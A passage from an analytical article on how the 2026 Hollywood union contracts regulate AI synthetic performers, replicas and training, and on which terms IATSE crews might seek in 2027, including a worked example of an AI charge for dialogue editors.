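In film and television, the producer must instead show that the synthetic adds significant value, even compared with a digital replica of a real actor. The contract doesn't define significant value. A producer who wants a generated shopkeeper for two scenes only because it is cheaper should have a weak case, since a lower cost adds nothing to the film. But an arbitrator might accept the argument that the savings paid for a better ending.

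Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's executive director, expects the process to take about a month, which a producer would have to fit into the shooting schedule. He also thinks the producer's uncertainty about how an arbitrator would rule is "itself a deterrent". That may be true for a small part, such as a shopkeeper who appears in two scenes, but for a lead role in a series that runs for years, a studio could easily wait a month and pay a lawyer.

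### Whether the 2026 deals conceded too much

Marc Wells argued on the World Socialist Web Site that the unions had "abjectly surrendered". He was responding to a Hollywood Reporter article that attributed the quiet talks to the shortage of work, the unions' need for health plan money, and new leaders on both sides. Wells thought the unions were using hard times as an excuse when members most needed them to fight.

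Some of the results support him. The actors' minimum pay rises by 3 percent a year, compared with 7, 4 and 3.5 percent under the contract they won by striking in 2023, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios*. They also dropped the charge on synthetics. Both unions won little more on training than a right to be told and to ask for a meeting.

The unions' leaders answer that they made real gains without a strike. Sean Astin, the president of SAG-AFTRA, called the actors' contract "a very strong deal", and the union says it accepted the fourth year only after the employers made it worthwhile. Crabtree-Ireland told a labor summit that collective bargaining had been the "fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI. Tom Fontana, who leads the WGA's eastern branch, said the guilds would now concentrate on enforcement and keep monitoring AI.

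The unions have the stronger argument on replicas, because actors gained a minimum rate and a right to refuse AI dubbing. The value of the rule on synthetics depends on how the first arbitrations are decided. The large majorities are weak evidence for either side, since so few people voted. Members who didn't vote may have been content, or may have thought nothing better was available.

### Visual effects and other recent IATSE contracts

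IATSE has been adding workers who could be among the most exposed to AI. Most film crafts have long had union contracts, but visual effects workers historically did not, IATSE noted when Apple's effects workers applied for a union election. Marvel's visual effects workers voted to join in 2023, and those at Walt Disney Pictures followed. Effects workers at both companies and on the *Avatar* films later approved their first contracts, IATSE announced. In July 2026, on-set effects workers on several *Star Wars* productions also joined, but they still have to negotiate a contract (Ray, 2026, *'Star Wars' On-Set Visual Effects Workers Unionize With IATSE*).

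The Apple contract has the clearest AI terms. Lang (2026), in *Apple Studios VFX Workers Secure First IATSE Union Contract*, reports that it includes the AI protections from the Basic Agreement and ties annual raises to those IATSE negotiates with the AMPTP. The 2027 talks will so affect these workers' pay, even though their contract is separate. They would get a better AI clause from those talks only if their contract also adopts later changes to the Basic Agreement.

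It took the Apple workers more than two years to get this contract. A large majority of the 17 workers signed union cards in June 2024, and when Apple would not recognize the union voluntarily, they won an election 12 to 0. The group is too small to stop a studio from making films, but in a dispute over displacement, its members could at least argue that they are covered employees.

Other recent IATSE deals seem to have been mostly about pay and benefits. Remote workers at DreamWorks Animation approved their first contract in August 2026 with 97 percent in favor. *Organizing success* (Robinson, 2026) lists equal wages, health coverage and pensions among the gains but does not mention AI terms. *Broadway Stagehands Avoid Strike After Reaching Tentative Agreement With Theater Operators* (Yee, 2026) reports that the stagehands of Local One, who had sought higher wages and benefits, reached a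 tentative agreement on November 24. The local planned to release the details before its December meeting.

### Which terms could work for crews

Grips set up the cranes, tracks and stands that support cameras and lights. A generated shot needs none of this equipment, so a studio can replace grips without copying their faces. Actors' rights over replicas therefore have no direct counterpart for most crew work.

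The crew's contract is stronger than the actors' in one respect, because Article L(h) already bars producers from making a crew member's consent to a scan a condition of the job. SAG-AFTRA told its members that under the actors' 2023 terms, a producer could refuse to hire an actor who would not consent to a replica. The actors' 2026 deal requires producers to have a business reason for requesting consent, but they don't automatically have to disclose it.

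The easiest term for IATSE to copy would be the requirement that studios give notice when they license films or series for AI training. The AMPTP has already agreed to this with two unions, and the licensed films also contain the work of IATSE crews. A studio that licenses a series to train a public video generator may have to notify the writers and actors, but it has no similar duty to the people who lit and edited the series. The actors' version applies only if the studio is paid, the company licensing the material is not affiliated with the studio, and the AI system is commercially available to the public. IATSE would need broader wording to cover models that studios train for themselves.

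The rule on synthetics would be more useful, because the producer has to justify the AI before using it. Under Article L, the union has to prove displacement afterwards, often without knowing who would otherwise have had the job. A crew version could require a studio to notify IATSE before replacing a physical set with a generated one and to explain what the generated set adds. It could also expose the studio to damages greater than the lost wages.

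The rule would be harder to apply to generated backgrounds, however. A synthetic performer usually takes one part that an actor could have played, while a generated background might replace three weeks of painting or show a view that nobody would have painted. Studios would also resist bargaining for a month over every background. IATSE could limit the rule to cases where AI replaces a whole set or most of a department's work.

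Minimum staffing is another possibility, and the writers already have a version of it. Their 2026 contract requires more streaming and pay television shows than before to employ two writers during production in addition to the showrunner. A similar rule for art departments might require at least one illustrator on any film above a certain budget. The union could easily enforce it by checking the crew list, without having to prove anything about AI. But a studio that used to hire three illustrators could comply by hiring one, and studios would have to pay an illustrator even on films that needed no concept art.

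The 2026 deals offer no obvious model for severance. IATSE could instead ask to base its existing displacement pay on the hours the benefit plans record across all employers, so that a camera assistant who had worked for five studios could qualify.

### A charge on AI, worked through for dialogue editors

Payments into benefit funds could suit crews particularly well, because employers already pay into the health and pension plans for each hour a crew member works. A dialogue editor cleans up and assembles the speech recorded on set. IATSE could propose this clause:

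*If a producer uses an AI System for dialogue editing and the hours of covered editors per episode fall below the average of the previous two seasons, the producer shall pay a charge for each missing hour.*

A ten-episode series might normally need two dialogue editors for 500 hours each. If they finish the season in 600 hours combined with AI, they lose 400 hours of work. A studio that pays them $60 an hour and contributes $8 an hour to the plans would save $27,200, before the cost of the software.

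The clause's effect depends on the size of the charge. If the studio had to pay only the missing benefit contributions, it would owe $3,200 and keep $24,000. The plans would lose nothing, but the charge would do little to discourage the studio from cutting hours. If the charge also covered wages, as the actors proposed for synthetics, the studio would save nothing on labor and would use AI only if it was faster or better. If the charge were one and a half times the wages, plus contributions, the studio would pay $39,200, and keeping the editors for the full 1,000 hours would be cheaper.

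The words "per episode" also keep the studio from being charged for making a shorter season. If the next season has only six episodes, the editors would need 600 hours without AI and 360 with it, so the studio would owe the charge on 240 hours. Under a clause that compared whole seasons, it would owe the charge on 640 hours, 400 of them due to the shorter season.

A new series has no previous seasons to compare against, so the union and the studios could agree on a standard number of hours for each type of show, based on the plans' records, though they would probably argue about it for weeks. A studio might also claim that its hours fell because the new season has fewer crowd scenes. The contract could follow the actors' rule on synthetics and require the producer to prove this.

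The studio could also send the recordings to an outside company that uses its own AI. To prevent that, the clause would need the words "uses, or pays anyone else to use".

Even a large charge paid into the plans would not replace the editors' wages. Each has lost 200 hours of work and might lose health coverage as a result, while the plan that covered them has more money. IATSE could ask the plans to credit the missing hours to the two editors who worked the previous season. They would then keep some of their benefits, though the studio might object that it was paying for work nobody did.

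The studios had no experience of using synthetic performers, so they rejected the fee actors proposed for them. They would struggle to give that reason for dialogue software, which they already use every week. But a fee on that software would cost them money from the first day, so they might fight it harder.

### Who has more bargaining power

Film crews can stop most conventional filming by refusing to work. TheWrap's *IATSE Says 'No Reason These Companies Can't Build in More Protections'* reported that IATSE, the Teamsters and the other crafts all said in 2024 that they didn't intend to extend their contracts past July 31. IATSE told its members to expect a vote on either a strike authorization or a deal. But the previous year's strikes had shut down production for 191 days and hit crews hard.

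After several years of falling employment, members may be even less able to afford a strike in 2027. Actors are in a similar position. Fuster (2026), in *Sean Astin Responds to SAG Actors' Outcry Over Health Insurance*, described many as struggling to pay their dues and qualify for health coverage. If the crews' plans also need more money, the union will have to divide whatever the studios are willing to concede between health care and AI. Benefits came first in 2024, and if they do again in 2027, the union could have less to trade by the time it gets to AI.

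The Broadway stagehands show what crews can do when an employer can't replace them, since theaters can't use AI to change scenes in front of a live audience. Their contract expired in July. *IATSE Reaches Tentative Agreement for Broadway Stagehands* (Phillips, 2026) reports that they authorized a strike in October and reached a tentative agreement just before the busy holiday season.

A film studio has more alternatives because it can buy finished footage from a non-union AI company, even during a strike. Higgsfield has already made a feature film, *Hell Grind*, almost without a crew. Most studio films still need sets, lights and crews, so AI suppliers probably couldn't replace much of a studio's schedule in 2027, but they might supply enough effects shots and animation to weaken a strike.

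IATSE could model a clause on the actors' ban on using replicas during a strike, asking studios not to use AI, or buy AI footage, to do the work of striking crews. The clause would have to stay in force after the contract expires, since that is when the union would be most likely to strike.

Crews' bargaining power also varies by craft. AI threatens illustrators more directly than it threatens grips, but a walkout by grips would stop a shoot much faster. The illustrators' best chance of a strong AI clause may therefore depend on whether grips, drivers and electricians would give up pay to win it.

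The other unions' pay deals will limit what IATSE can expect. The crews' raises in 2024 matched those the actors had won the year before, and the studios will probably offer crews about 3 percent a year this time. AI terms have differed more between unions. In 2024, crews did not get the writers' right to refuse to use AI.

The studios also want a longer contract from IATSE. They pushed the writers and actors for longer contracts, and the directors' new agreement lasts four years as well, according to the DGA (2026). A normal three-year contract for crews would expire on July 31, 2030, one month after the actors' contract and three months after the writers'. All three unions could then threaten to strike in the same summer. With a four-year contract, which would end in 2031, IATSE would bargain after the others had settled.

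The fourth year is therefore worth a lot to the studios, and IATSE could demand a charge on AI or a staffing minimum in return. Accepting fixed AI rules until 2031 would be risky, given how much video generators have improved since 2024. If the union agrees to four years, it could ask for the right to reopen Article L halfway through, and to strike over AI if those talks fail.
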